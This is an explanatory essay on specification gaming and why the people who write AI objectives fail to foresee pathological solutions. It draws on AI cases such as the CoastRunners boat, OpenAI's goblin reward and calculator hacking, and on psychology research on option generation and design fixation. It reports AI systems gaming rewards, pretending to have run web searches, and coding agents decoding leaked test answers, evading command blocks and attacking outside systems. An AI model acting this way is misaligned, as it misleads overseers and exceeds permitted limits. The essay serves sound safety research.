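# Design fixation and the failure to foresee pathological solutions to AI objectives

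## Objectives, optimisers and unforeseen strategies

An objective is the measure that developers train or instruct an AI system to maximise. Many objectives are reward functions, which score each situation or action so that the system learns to maximise the total. Others are graders (programs or models that score a finished answer) or goals written in ordinary language. The person or team that writes the objective is the specifier. Specifiers usually cannot measure what they care about directly, so they use a close substitute that is easier to measure. The difference between the two makes pathological solutions possible. These are strategies that score highly on the objective but fail the specifier's purpose.

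Researchers call a system's use of such a strategy specification gaming. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, define it as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome", and had by then collected around 60 examples. Recent work on language models more often calls it reward hacking. The difference between the terms matters little, and researchers use them loosely. Thaman (2026), for example, writes of reward hacking in OpenAI's o3 model and of "specification-gaming-like" behaviour in chess-playing agents.

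Developers who foresee a pathological solution can rewrite the objective before training starts, but very often nobody foresees it. Few researchers have studied the people who write AI objectives, so most of the evidence on why they miss these solutions, and on what might help them miss fewer, comes from psychology, engineering design and risk analysis.

### Two cases from one laboratory

In 2016 OpenAI used reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by reward, to train an agent to play the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. The game awards points for hitting targets along the route but does not directly reward progress around the course. According to OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), the researchers assumed that a high score would go with finishing the race. The trained agent instead scored highly without finishing the course, by steering into an isolated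 lagoon and turning in a wide circle to knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It scored on average 20% more than human players, even though its boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way along the track.

The mistake was treating the score as a measure of how well the agent raced. The learning algorithm itself worked correctly, and Krakovna and colleagues point out that someone testing algorithms could fairly count a result like this as a success, since the agent found a new way to get a high score.

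The second case, ten years later, concerns ChatGPT's references to goblins. Users could for a time select a "Nerdy" personality, and OpenAI trained its models towards that style with a dedicated reward signal. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a side effect: "We unknowingly gave particularly high rewards for metaphors with creatures." In an audit of its training data, the company compared answers to the same problem with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". The Nerdy reward gave higher scores to the answers with those words in 76.2% of the datasets. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin".

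As creature words became more common under the Nerdy prompt, their use without it grew at nearly the same relative rate. OpenAI attributes this to a feedback loop in which rewarded answers contained these words, some of the models' own answers went into later training data, and the next model used the words more readily.

This is a milder example of specification gaming than the boat. A creature metaphor really is playful, so no single mention of a goblin defeated the purpose of the reward, and any harm came from the repetition and spread. But it is better evidence about foresight. The people who set the reward report that they did not know what they were rewarding, and about four months passed between the first clear sighting in November 2025 and the retirement of the Nerdy personality in March 2026.

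### The unforeseen maximum

*Unforeseen maximum*, a page on Arbital, a website of explanatory essays on AI alignment, uses symbols to describe the structure these cases share. U is the objective and V is the specifier's true aim. A policy, π, is a complete strategy for the system, and E[U | π] is the expected score if the system follows π.

The specifier considers some set of policies, Π_N, and finds that π1 scores best among them. The specifier also judges that π1 serves V, and concludes that a system built to maximise U will do good. But the system searches a different and larger set, Π_M. That set contains π1, and it also contains π0, which the specifier never considered. The difficulty arises when three things hold together:

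- Over Π_N, the policy with the highest E[U | π] is π1.
- Over Π_M, the policy with the highest E[U | π] is π0.
- E[V | π0] ≪ E[V | π1], meaning that π0 serves the true aim far worse.

In the boat race, U is the game score and V is finishing quickly. Π_N contains various ways of racing, including π1, which is to complete the course well. The strategy π0 is to circle in the lagoon.

The specifier's reasoning about Π_N can be sound. Among ways of racing, finishing the course well may be the best way to score, and it is what the researchers wanted. The mistake is to infer that the best strategy the specifier thought of is also the best one available. Studying π1 more closely will therefore not expose the mistake.

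How much of Π_M a system reaches depends on how well it searches. Krakovna and colleagues note that a weak algorithm may miss an intricate solution that a strong one finds, so an objective can look sound for years and then fail (Arbital similarly notes that behaviour may change suddenly as a system gains options). Their claim concerns how strange the solutions get. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, found mixed results on how often stronger systems game their objectives.

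The goblin case fits the schema a little loosely, since OpenAI showed that creature words raised the reward but not that they maximised it. This hardly matters in practice, because training pushes a system towards whatever scores better than its current behaviour, whether or not that leads to the maximum reward.

#### Schmidhuber's compression goal

Arbital's main example predates both cases. Jürgen Schmidhuber, director of the Swiss AI institute IDSIA, gave a talk at the 2009 Singularity Summit titled "Compression Progress: The Algorithmic Principle Behind Curiosity, Creativity, Art, Science, Music, Humor" (The New Atlantis, 2009). Compressing data means finding a shorter description of it. The law of gravitation reduces a long table of planetary positions to a few equations, so scientific discoveries can be seen as gains in compression. According to Arbital, Schmidhuber proposed the sum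 of such gains over time as the best and most moral goal for an AI, and expected it to motivate science and art.

In the question period Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, suggested that the objective would also motivate the AI to build a device that encrypts a highly regular stream of 1s and 0s with a random key, shows the AI the result, and then reveals the key. The encrypted stream looks like noise, so the AI has to store it bit by bit until it gets the key, after which it can store just the key and a simple rule. If the device emits a million bits, and the rule and key together take up a thousand, the AI gains 999,000 bits of compression. The device can then repeat the process with a new key, so the AI gains compression faster than it could by doing astronomy.

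In the schema, U is total gain in compression, V is what Schmidhuber valued, and Π_N is the set of activities he had in mind. Of these, π1 ("do art and science") seemed to maximise U, and it also achieved most of V. Π_M contains π1 too, but it also contains π0, the encrypting device, which scores far higher on U and almost nothing on V.

Nobody has built such a system, so this remains an argument about where the objective's maximum lies. The account of the exchange also comes from one side, since Yudkowsky wrote much of Arbital's alignment material. Arbital's *Missing the weird alternative* is careful to list the episode under "alleged historical cases", next to a proposal to train an AI on pictures of smiling faces. Yudkowsky replied to that proposal that tiny molecular smiley faces would score better than happy people. We don't know what Schmidhuber had considered before going on stage.

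#### The odds of listing the right option

Suppose that m options are available, that one of them scores highest on U, and that the specifier considers n of them, picked at random. The chance that the highest-scoring option is among them is n/m. If there are 1,000 options, considering 20 gives a 2% chance, considering 40 gives a 4% chance, and a 50% chance requires considering 500. No one can count m for a real task, so these figures are only illustrative, but they show how little the specifier gains by adding more options at random.

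People do not consider options at random. They look first for options they think are good, and a pathological solution is by definition one the specifier thinks is bad, so the chance of considering it may be lower than n/m. The chance may also be higher, for example if the specifier has already seen a boat go round in circles. The direction and size of the difference depend on how ideas come to mind, so research on that question matters more here than the formula.

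### Four failures that look alike afterwards

A failure of imagination is only one of four possible explanations for a pathological solution, but it becomes the usual one because the solution tends to seem obvious once it has turned up.

Perhaps nobody imagined the strategy. Krakovna and colleagues suspect this where a specification rests on false assumptions about the environment, which they describe as "details that simply never occurred to the designer". This is a plausible guess by experienced people, but they did not measure it. The oversight in the goblin reward is better documented because OpenAI's own staff reported it.

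Somebody may also have thought of the problem but judged it unlikely or unimportant. When OpenAI first counted, after the launch of GPT-5.1, it found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. The company knew of the habit from then on, but it did not find the increase especially alarming and misjudged how the habit would develop.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, describes a failure that was badly underestimated even after it was known. GPT-5.1 had developed "calculator hacking", in which it used its web browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. OpenAI was not tracking this behaviour at the time, but had added it to its list of tracked failures by GPT-5.4. For that model, the team's method forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns of conversation, but the actual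 rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. The researchers attribute most of the error to differences between their simulation and the live product. More imagination would not have helped, because they already knew what calculator hacking was.

A third possibility is that the specifier knew of the strategy but could not find a way to exclude it. Krakovna and colleagues describe an imaginary traffic system that has to satisfy its users. It can do this by giving good directions or by nudging people towards destinations that are easier to reach. The second strategy is easy to understand, but Krakovna and colleagues see no clear line between it and the first.

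Finally, somebody may have known about the problem and kept quiet. Public accounts seldom reveal this, because there is usually no record of what people chose not to say. The goblin inquiry is a possible example of how much can depend on one person speaking up. OpenAI was investigating verbal tics in general, and it included creature words in that first check because a safety researcher who had come across a few of them asked for it.

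This section concerns strategies that nobody imagined, as opposed to those that someone imagined but did not mention. The distinction matters for judging remedies, because a practice meant to help people imagine more strategies may instead help them voice ones they had already imagined. In a premortem, for example, people assume that a plan has already failed and explain why. Someone may add an item to the list because the exercise gave them a new idea, or because it made them comfortable raising an old one, and the list alone does not show which happened.

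### Forbidding one strategy at a time

Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* explains why forbidding a pathological solution, though the natural response, so often fails. A maximiser ranks its options by U. If the specifier adds a penalty that removes the top option, the maximiser moves to the next one, which is often similar, because whatever made the first option score well makes similar options score well too.

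Arbital gives the example of an AI whose goal is human happiness. The programmers catch it planning to give people heroin and add a 100-point penalty for doing so. The AI then plans to give them cocaine instead. When the programmers penalise every drug on the official schedules, it sets out to invent a drug that is not listed. They eventually define and penalise "the AI forcibly administering any psychoactive drug", so the AI plans to build a separate machine to do it, then to pay humans to do it, then to run an advertising campaign for heroin. After each penalty, the AI's behaviour looks fine until it becomes a little more capable, new options enter Π_M, and one of them scores highest on the amended objective.

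The earlier arithmetic shows the same thing from the specifier's side. Suppose that five of the 1,000 options score higher than π1, instead of one. A random list of 20 then has a 9.6% chance of containing at least one of them. But if each patch removes only one strategy, the specifier has to find all five, and the chance that the list contains all five is about two in a billion.

Patching works in some settings, but Arbital lists three conditions that together should make it fail. The system chooses by consequences or searches in some similar way, the domain is too rich for anyone to list everything near the forbidden option, and the system lacks an exact statement of what the specifier values. The second condition doesn't hold in noughts and crosses, where a person can check every square. The third doesn't hold in chess, where the program has an exact definition of winning, so nobody needs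 an endless series of patches to define good play.

A comment under the page disputes how much this matters. The commenter agrees that "maximise X, but not in these bad ways" is a hopeless way to build an advanced system, and so expects sensible people not to build one that way. The problem would then be an objection to one kind of design, which developers would already have abandoned for another.

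Practice in 2026 only partly supports this. OpenAI did address the cause of the goblin problem by removing the reward signal responsible and filtering creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had begun training before anyone found the cause, so the company also patched the model's behaviour with an instruction in Codex, its coding tool. Willison (2026) published the instruction, which forbids talk of goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, "or other animals or creatures", unless the subject is plainly relevant. The final phrase covers creatures that the list doesn't name. OpenAI's account doesn't show a different tic replacing the creatures, though, so the episode is a better example of the habit of patching than of its failure.

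Coding agents are better evidence of substitution. Rogero describes how the Qwen developers blocked certain actions on GitHub, a code-hosting site, and found their agents trying other commands to get around the block. When agents could not find leaked test answers on the open web, some went to the test's source code and decoded the answers, or looked for copies on other sites. In at least one case, agents attacked outside computer systems.

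Forbidding reward hacking in general did not work much better in 2025. Rogero reprints results from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, for one task on which a model reward hacked in 80% of attempts. Adding "Please do not cheat" left the rate at 80%, and "Please do not reward hack" lowered it to 70%. When the model was asked to use only methods that the task's designer likely intended, the rate was 95%. Such round percentages suggest few attempts per wording, so the 95% is decent evidence that this request did not work but poor evidence that it backfired.

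### Do systems trained on human text search like people?

The boat agent started with no information about how people race, but a language model starts with an enormous amount of human writing, which raises a serious objection. If training starts among strategies that people have already described, then encrypting devices and molecular smiley faces are far from its starting point, and the system should be likely to try roughly what a thoughtful person would expect. OpenAI proposed a version of this idea in 2016, suggesting that an agent trained to imitate human players would finish the race because nearly all humans try to.

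Some evidence supports the objector. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes many attempts to get open models to learn exploits through reinforcement learning on coding tasks. The models learned them "very slowly, if at all", unless the researchers told them to look for exploits. Many of the hacks in Rogero's survey are also familiar. Models write the expected answers straight into their programs or look up a published solution, as students sometimes do. Models also often explain their strategies in terms people can follow. Rogero quotes Thaman's finding that 72% of reward hacking episodes came with an explicit rationale in the model's written reasoning, often one that framed the exploit as legitimate problem-solving.

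However, a model that starts with prior knowledge can still settle on a bad strategy. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) adapted the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small test environments, into text. Each environment has a visible reward and a hidden measure of what the designers want. Without any training on the task, leading models earned high visible reward but failed the hidden measure in several environments. In one environment where they seemed to behave safely, they had misunderstood the situation. Further reinforcement learning, on models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, did not correct the failures. The models were competent enough to find a locally rewarding strategy immediately, and they settled on it before they came across the safe one. Prior knowledge did narrow the search, as the objector would predict, but around the wrong strategy. The designers built these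 traps themselves, so the experiment provides no evidence about strategies nobody foresaw.

Calculator hacking bears more directly on that. It arose in a model trained on human text, and the model's developers did not have it on their list of failures to track. It is also rather odd behaviour, though fairly easy to understand once described.

How much a model is trained after the text stage probably matters a good deal. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, writes that methods relying on a model's generalisation from human text are not robust to further optimisation. If such a model is trained hard enough on very difficult objectives, it can learn to bend its well-behaved reasoning to fit the goal. Pachocki adds that large training runs are experiments whose results sometimes surprise the people running them. This is testimony rather than published data, but it comes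 from someone who sees the runs. The effect of further training would also explain why EleutherAI's modest experiments found so little while the big laboratories keep finding new cases.

Cawley's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (2026) reports that the latest systems from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives figures from the security start-up Gray Swan. Across 25 scenarios, GPT-6.2 Astra reward hacked at a rate of 0.8%, and Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 at 4.1%, compared with 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. This is real progress on known forms of gaming, but somebody had to think up the 25 scenarios, and a low score is little evidence of how a model behaves in situations they didn't think of.

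Even if the objection were correct and a language model could only use strategies that some human had written about, Π_M would still include strategies recorded by a great many people, while Π_N would include only those that came to mind for a few specifiers on the day they wrote the objective. Specifiers can also fail to think of something they already know about, as happened with goblins at OpenAI.

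## Which possibilities come to mind first

Arbital calls one explanation for such oversights "missing the weird alternative". The hypothesis is that people trying to achieve a goal look for methods that are good by their own values and normal by everyday standards. A pathological solution is often neither, so they would not think of it, however well it scores. Arbital suggests that Schmidhuber did not think of the encrypting device because it was weird and less attractive than art and science.

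Arbital offers several psychological reasons why people fail to foresee these solutions. One is that people search only for options they would like. Someone trying to open a stuck jar doesn't think of dynamite, because options that bad aren't worth searching. Another is that people skip options that violate generalisations they rely on, such as that tiny molecular objects rarely solve a problem. But maximising the number of smiles favours tiny molecular ones, because more of them fit into the universe.

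People may also not search for other solutions at all. If an AI's objective is to produce smiles, they may notice that making people happy produces smiles and never ask whether something else would produce more. They may imagine that smiles are one interest among several for the AI, when its choices depend only on how many smiles they produce.

Two further reasons concern people who resist the point after hearing it. People have a habit of arguing that a plan they want serves someone else's goal, as when employees who want a raise say it will help the project. This habit may lead them to treat a rival plan that scores higher on the objective as an opponent's argument. People who admire the objective itself, such as democracy, may also hear the criticism as an attack on democracy.

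All of this is speculation, as Arbital acknowledges by introducing the main reasons with "Arguendo" (for the sake of argument) and calling the exercise "psychologizing". It also raises an objection to its own first reason, since chess players have no trouble thinking of moves they would hate their opponent to make. Its suggested answer is that taking another's perspective requires a deliberate step, which people may skip if they feel warmly towards the AI. Even if they take that step, they may imagine only familiar motives. An AI that kills people out of hatred is easy to imagine, but one that wants to turn everything into tiny smiley faces is harder, because nobody in our ancestors' world had such a goal.

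Psychologists have tested the claims about goodness and normality, but with meals and hobbies rather than AI objectives. Their experiments didn't test the claims about resistance.

### Good options and common options

Option generation is the process by which possible actions, causes or outcomes come to mind before anyone judges them. *Why we should talk about option generation in decision-making research* (Kalis, Kaiser and Mojzisch, 2013) distinguishes it from listing everything one could do, which would include buying seven cans of tomatoes and buying eight. The options people generate usually carry some evaluation already.

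In *What Comes to Mind?*, Bear, Bensinger and colleagues (2018) measured how much the first number people think of reflects the average and the ideal. They asked 100 people for the first number that came to mind for everyday quantities, such as the hours of television a person watches in a day, with a timer counting down from five seconds. Another 100 people estimated either the average or the ideal for the same quantities. For television, the mean first number was 2.87 hours, between the mean estimates of the ideal (1.63 hours) and the average (3.38 hours). The first number fell between the ideal and the average for 26 of the 40 quantities, about twice as many as chance would produce. The average mattered more than the ideal, with coefficients of 0.77 and 0.18 in a regression predicting the first numbers.

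The exceptions include drinking and swearing. Participants estimated that a fraternity member has 11 drinks on an average weekend and thought about 7 would be ideal, but the first number that came to mind was nearly 16. For swearing, the first number was also higher than the average. Apparently, a vivid stereotype of excess can outweigh the pull towards the ideal.

In a second experiment, Bear and colleagues controlled what people knew by inventing a hobby called "flubbing". They showed 400 participants how many minutes each of 100 people had spent on it in a week, with a health grade for each amount. Some participants learned that more flubbing was healthier, and others that it was dangerous beyond a few minutes. The first number that came to mind averaged 60 minutes when flubbing was healthy and 34 when it was dangerous. Participants' estimates of the average amount differed much less,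 at 49 and 41 minutes, so they had not simply misremembered the data.

The researchers then compared formulas for the chance that an amount x comes to mind. Adding frequency and goodness together fitted worse than multiplying them:

chance of x ∝ frequency(x) × goodness(x) + a small constant

Because the two factors are multiplied, a low value on either is enough to make an option rare. This fits Arbital's suggestion quite closely, although people may not ordinarily separate the two factors. Bear and Knobe (2016), in *Normality*, argue that people have a single idea of what is normal, which combines what is common with what is good.

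#### Treating immoral acts as impossible

*By default, people treat immoral actions as impossible* (Phillips, 2017) describes experiments that Phillips ran with Fiery Cushman. Participants read about people with a problem, such as a car that breaks down on the way to the airport, and judged whether certain actions were possible. The 144 items included ordinary actions (taking a taxi), physically impossible ones (levitating), immoral ones (hijacking a car) and irrational ones (selling the car for a ride). Half of the participants had 1.5 seconds to answer, and the other half had as long as they liked.

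Time to reflect made no real difference to judgments of ordinary actions. Participants who had that time rarely called immoral or irrational actions impossible, but those in a hurry did so almost 40% of the time. Watkins and Brandt (2019), in *The moral landscape of war*, replicated the effect for immoral acts in a registered report, a format in which a journal reviews the plan before the researchers collect data. The effect varied with how immoral the act was; for example, it differed between killing a person and torturing a child. They also set some of the stories in a war, where killing combatants is permissible, but this did not change the effect in the way they had expected.

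These results support the hypothesis only indirectly, because the experimenters named each action, whereas a specifier has to think of it. Even in a hurry, participants accepted most of the immoral and irrational actions as possible, and with time to reflect they accepted nearly all of them. Specifiers usually have more than 1.5 seconds, but reflection in these experiments corrected people's judgments of actions that had been named for them. It may do much less to help someone think of an action that nobody has mentioned.

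#### Dinner after dental surgery

The most direct evidence comes from *Generating options and choosing between them rely on distinct forms of value* (Morris, Phillips and colleagues, 2021), which reports nine experiments with 3,972 people. In the first, participants imagined that they had just had dental surgery and had to avoid food that was moist, chewy or full of seeds. They had 30 seconds to choose a dinner. They then listed every food that had come to mind, including those they had immediately rejected, and rated how much they generally liked each one and how well it suited the restrictions.

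Participants mostly thought of foods they generally liked, then chose ones that suited the occasion. They rated 66% of the foods that came to mind above the midpoint for general liking and 13% below it. Many of these foods did not suit the occasion, with 49% rated above the midpoint for suitability and 33% below it. Of the foods they finally chose, 85% were rated above the midpoint for suitability and 3% below it.

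The foods people like might come to mind only because people eat them often. A later experiment measured both liking and frequency of eating, and liking predicted what came to mind nearly three times as strongly. This is slightly at odds with Bear and colleagues' finding that averages mattered more than ideals, but the tasks were very different. Participants in the food study chose a meal, while those in Bear and colleagues' study typed a number and had no decision to make.

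Morris and colleagues also created new preferences by giving participants between 1 and 12 points for choosing different months of the year. They then asked for a month whose third letter comes late in the alphabet, and stressed that the earlier points were irrelevant. Months that had earned more points still came to mind more often, but the effect was small. The slope in the first of these studies implies that the odds of thinking of the highest-scoring month were about 1.4 times those of the lowest. The very lowest-scoring months also got a slight boost, presumably because extremes are memorable. When participants lost points for choosing months instead of earning them, a month's value made no detectable difference.

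### A quick sample, then a careful choice

The results suggest that people choose in two steps. First, a few options come to mind, and an option is more likely to do so if the person roughly remembers it as having been good across past situations. Morris and colleagues call this remembered value "cached" because the mind stores it in advance and does not recalculate it. Second, the person works out how well each of those options suits the present situation and picks the best. *How we know what not to think* (Phillips, Morris and Cushman, 2019), a review of work across the cognitive sciences, likewise concludes that the actions people consider by default are both likely to occur and generally valuable.

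If the first step omits a possibility, the second step cannot make up for it. Suppose a specifier wonders how an agent might score highly in the boat race, and ten ordinary ways of racing each have a frequency and a goodness of 1. The lagoon strategy might have a frequency of 0.02, because hardly anyone races that way, and a goodness of 0.05, because it is a terrible way to race. Its weight is the product of the two, 0.001.

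People in Morris and colleagues' experiments typically reported considering between two and four options, so in this example the specifier considers four of the eleven. The table shows the chance that the lagoon is among those four, and how that chance changes if one or both handicaps are removed.

| How the lagoon strategy seems to the specifier | Weight | Chance that it is among the four |
|---|---|---|
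| Unusual and bad | 0.001 | 0.05% |
| Unusual, but not bad | 0.02 | 1% |
| Bad, but not unusual | 0.05 | 2.4% |
| Neither | 1 | 36% |

If the lagoon came to mind, the specifier would only have to compare scores to see that it has the highest. In the top row, it comes to mind about once in 2,000 attempts. A specifier who manages to set aside all personal preferences moves to the second row, where the chance is twenty times higher but still only 1%.

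The frequency is invented, but the goodness has some basis in data. In the formula that best fitted the flubbing experiment, the unhealthiest amounts had about a twentieth of the weight of the healthiest. The months experiment suggests that goodness has a much weaker influence. If being bad reduced the lagoon's weight only as much as low pay reduced a month's odds, the specifier would think of the lagoon about 0.7% of the time, and the rate would be that low almost entirely because the lagoon is unusual. The experiments therefore support the idea that unusual options and bad options both come to mind less often, but they don't settle which effect matters more for a specifier.

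### Why the habit usually pays

For most decisions, it works well to consider only a few actions that are generally valuable. Morris and colleagues simulated an agent with 1,000 possible actions and a budget of 1,025 units of time, in which evaluating an action took one unit and carrying one out took 25. The agent could evaluate every action and make one excellent choice, or act 41 times without evaluating, relying on general value alone. When general value was an imperfect guide to the present situation, the agents that earned the most evaluated between 2 and 12 actions, chosen for their general value. They did much better than agents that evaluated actions chosen at random.

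*Action subsampling supports policy compression in large action spaces* (2025) similarly argues that sampling options by their general value is a shortcut that works across many tasks for people who consider few options and keep their decision rules simple. Cushman put the idea more simply in a 2017 interview with the Harvard Gazette, saying that people should not be doing immoral or irrational things anyway, so it is practical to call them impossible and spend the time on something else.

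Relying on the first options that come to mind can work well in chess. Gary Klein and colleagues reported in 1995 that the first moves chess players thought of were much better than a random choice of legal moves. Mills and Phillips cite that study in *What comes to mind?* (2022) among the evidence that people can almost immediately find a few good options in an effectively infinite set. Players don't have time to work through every legal move and every reply, but skilled players have seen enough positions to have a reliable sense of what tends to work.

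But a chess player wants to win, and the rules reward winning, so the player's sense of which moves are good is also a sense of which moves score. When an objective has a pathological solution, that solution scores well but isn't what the specifier wants. The better a specifier's instincts about how to race a boat, the less they may help in predicting an agent that isn't trying to race.

The simulation also rewards agents for what they earn on average, so an agent that finds a good action loses little by missing the best one. Someone predicting what a maximiser will do has to find the best strategy, not just a good one. Morris and colleagues also say they were not modelling once-in-a-lifetime decisions, such as where to go to college. In their results, evaluating every option became nearly as good as the shortcut when there were few options and acting used a lot of resources. Writing the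 objective for a long training run is surely similar to choosing a college, at least in how serious a mistake can be, but it doesn't come with a short list of options.

### Goodness or relevance?

Mills and Phillips doubt that general value drives option generation. They argue that when people are asked to think of crimes, murder comes to mind before jaywalking, although jaywalking is much less bad. They propose that people search using whichever features matter most in how they think about a category. Value is often, but not always, one of these features.

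They tested this on seven categories, including zoo animals, jobs, vegetables and chain restaurants. One group of participants listed the members that came to mind. Others compared pairs of members to produce a set of features, then rated how well each feature described each member. The researchers used these ratings to find which features predicted what came to mind. For zoo animals, these included being striking and being dangerous, so not all the predictive features were desirable.

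Another 300 people had 30 seconds at a time to list category members with a given feature, such as zoo animals with large feet for their body size. The features that people could search by more easily also tended to be better predictors of what came to mind without any prompt. The correlation was 0.61 across the seven categories, ranging from 0.28 for jobs to 0.91 for chain restaurants.

This challenges a simple reading of "missing the weird alternative", on which badness alone would keep an option out of mind. It fits some oddities in the earlier experiments, such as the hard-drinking fraternity member. It may also explain why people so readily think of an AI that hates them, which is bad but typical of AIs in fiction. However, the murder example appeals to intuition, and Mills and Phillips studied lists of things, not possible actions. They leave testing this on decisions to future work.

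The two accounts make much the same prediction for specifiers, because circling in a lagoon is a bad way to race and also lacks every feature of a typical way to race. The accounts differ on what might help. If relevance is what matters, a specifier who thinks about "ways to collect points" instead of "ways to race" is searching a different category, one in which circling in a lagoon is much more typical.

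### Predicting something with other preferences

Good options may still come to mind when people deliberately look for bad ones. Morris and colleagues asked some people which meal they would most want someone to cook for them and others which they would least want, then asked both groups what had come to mind. Liked foods came up in the search for a bad meal over six times as often as disliked foods came up in the search for a good one. Part of the difference could arise because people know more foods they like than foods they dislike. A version using months of the year avoids that problem and had a similar result, but the researchers call it preliminary.

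The habit persisted when people chose for someone else. In another of their experiments, 90 people planned a meal for a friend with particular dietary needs, knowing they would not eat any of it. General liking was still more than three times as strong a predictor of which foods came to mind as suitability for the friend. But a friend also wants to enjoy the meal, so general liking is a reasonable place to start.

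A random draw has no preferences, which makes it a better stand-in for an optimiser with alien preferences. In *Children use positive prescriptive information when asked to predict random samples*, Kominsky, Knobe and Bonawitz (2024) found that information about what is good influences children's predictions even of random draws. Adult specialists may well be less influenced by it.

Yudkowsky takes a historical example of the same mistake from evolutionary biology. In the 1960s the zoologist V. C. Wynne-Edwards argued that animals restrain their own breeding for the good of the group, since groups that outgrow their food supply die out. In the 1970s Michael Wade applied selection to whole groups in the laboratory by repeatedly founding new populations of flour beetles from those with the fewest adults. The populations became smaller, partly through changes in how much the beetles cannibalised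 their young. Natural selection doesn't favour a solution for being humane, and a person who finds restraint attractive might easily not think of cannibalism.

The case is weaker than it sounds because Wade also found changes in the beetles' fecundity and development time. Cannibalism was one route among several, so a prediction of lower fecundity would not have been foolish. Wynne-Edwards was also using field observations to explain animals in the wild, not predicting the results of Wade's experiment. Yudkowsky's claim that personal taste shaped the theory is an interpretation that the beetle experiment cannot confirm.

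Most participants in these experiments chose for themselves or for another person, or judged what another person could do. None predicted how a system that maximises a stated objective would behave, as a specifier must. A closer test would give people an objective, pay them for naming the strategy that scores highest on it, and vary separately how bad and how unusual that strategy is.

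## How examples and precedents narrow design ideas

A single example can also change what comes to mind, even within minutes. People who look at an existing design before inventing a new one tend to repeat parts of it, sometimes including parts that their instructions forbid. Researchers call it design fixation when designers stick to known examples or first ideas without realizing it, which limits the solutions they consider. This could matter a good deal to specifiers, who can often start from someone else's reward function and may have read about famous cases of specification gaming, such as the boat in the lagoon.

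### Pliers, water jars and bridges

The idea grew out of older research on puzzles. In 1931 the psychologist Norman Maier asked people to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to reach both at once. One solution was to tie a pair of pliers to one cord and swing it like a pendulum, but people think of pliers as a tool for gripping. In a problem that Karl Duncker made famous in 1945, people had to use a box as a shelf for a candle, but many saw the box only as a container. The tendency for an object's usual function to hide its other uses became known as functional fixedness. It may make some specification gaming harder to predict. In calculator hacking, for example, GPT-5.1 found an unusual use for its web browser.

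Abraham Luchins studied a different block in 1942, now called mental set, in which a method that has worked before keeps people from seeing another. His participants had to measure out a volume of water using three jars. Smith, in *The Constraining Effects of Initial Ideas*, reprints a series of ten such problems. In the first, jars A, B and C hold 8, 35 and 3 units, and the target is 21. The solution is to fill B, then pour off enough to fill A once and C twice:

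B − A − 2C = 35 − 8 − 6 = 21

The same recipe solves the next eight problems. In the ninth, the jars hold 14, 36 and 8 units and the target is 6, so the recipe works, but so does A − C. In the tenth, the jars hold 28, 76 and 3 units and the target is 25. The recipe gives 42, while A − C gives 25. People usually kept using the recipe when the shorter method was available, and many called a problem insoluble when the recipe could not solve it. People who had not learned the recipe solved that problem quickly.

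A method that fails outright gives people a reason to look for another. People specifying AI objectives more often have a familiar reward function that trains a passable agent, which gives them no such reason.

*Studying Design Fixation with a Computer-Based Task* (Neroni, Vasconcelos and Crilly, 2017) adapted Luchins' puzzle to engineering. Participants used a computer game to design the cheapest bridge that could carry a train. One group of 18 began with five rivers where a bridge would stand only if it used every available anchor point. On later rivers, leaving some anchor points unused was cheaper, but 83% of this group used them all at least once, compared with 44% of a group that saw the same rivers in a different order.

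The comparison group was not neutral, because its first river could be crossed within budget only by leaving anchor points unused. Part of the gap may therefore come from the benefit of that early counterexample. The experiment is still useful because the participants became fixed on an approach they had worked out themselves, without being shown a design to copy. A specifier who has never read anyone else's reward function could do the same.

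### The 1991 experiments

David Jansson and Steven Smith gave design fixation its name in 1991. They asked engineering students to sketch as many designs as they could for a car-mounted bicycle rack, a measuring cup for blind people or a disposable spill-proof coffee cup. Half the students saw a sample design first, and the rest saw only the problem. The samples contained deliberate flaws so that the researchers could more easily tell copied features from good ideas that students had reached independently.

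According to Smith's review, students who had seen a sample design produced as many designs as those who had not, but they were far more likely to include the sample's features. The sample measuring cup lacked an overflow device, which the design needed, and students who saw it tended to leave the device out too. A copied omission is probably harder to notice than a copied part.

The most striking result comes from the coffee cup task. *Disposable Spill-Proof Coffee Cup*, a reproduction of the brief, lists three requirements: one-handed use, durability, and no straws or mouthpieces. The sample design had a leaky straw and a mouthpiece. Although the experimenters pointed out these faults and forbade them, students who had seen the sample still put straws and mouthpieces in their own designs.

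A further experiment found the effect in professional engineers. The groups were small, if an anonymous online outline of the paper, 导图社区's *Design fixation* (2023), is right. The outline lists 13 professionals and, for the measuring cup, 15 students without the sample and 16 with it.

Smith, Thomas Ward and Jay Schumacher found similar copying in 1993 when they asked people to invent toys and alien creatures. Some participants first saw three different creatures, all with four legs, two antennae and a tail. They gave their own creatures these features far more often than the other participants did, even when asked to make them as different from the examples as possible. Showing several examples therefore does not prevent copying if the examples share a hidden assumption.

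### When the effect appears

*Fixation Effects* (Purcell, Williams and colleagues, 1993) reports that earlier attempts to reproduce the 1991 results had largely failed, and that what looked like fixation in some conditions was closely related to people's familiarity with existing products. Purcell, Williams and colleagues ran a new experiment with designers from several disciplines and added a second sample design. Fixation appeared clearly when both the discipline and the sample matched the original experiment. Designers from other disciplines did not fixate on the original sample, and nobody fixated on the new one.

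The researchers Terry Purcell and John Gero concluded that designers fixate on examples whose principles belong to their own expertise. A mechanical engineer can readily build on a familiar mechanism but may get no ideas from an unfamiliar one. This suggests that expertise may increase the risk of fixation.

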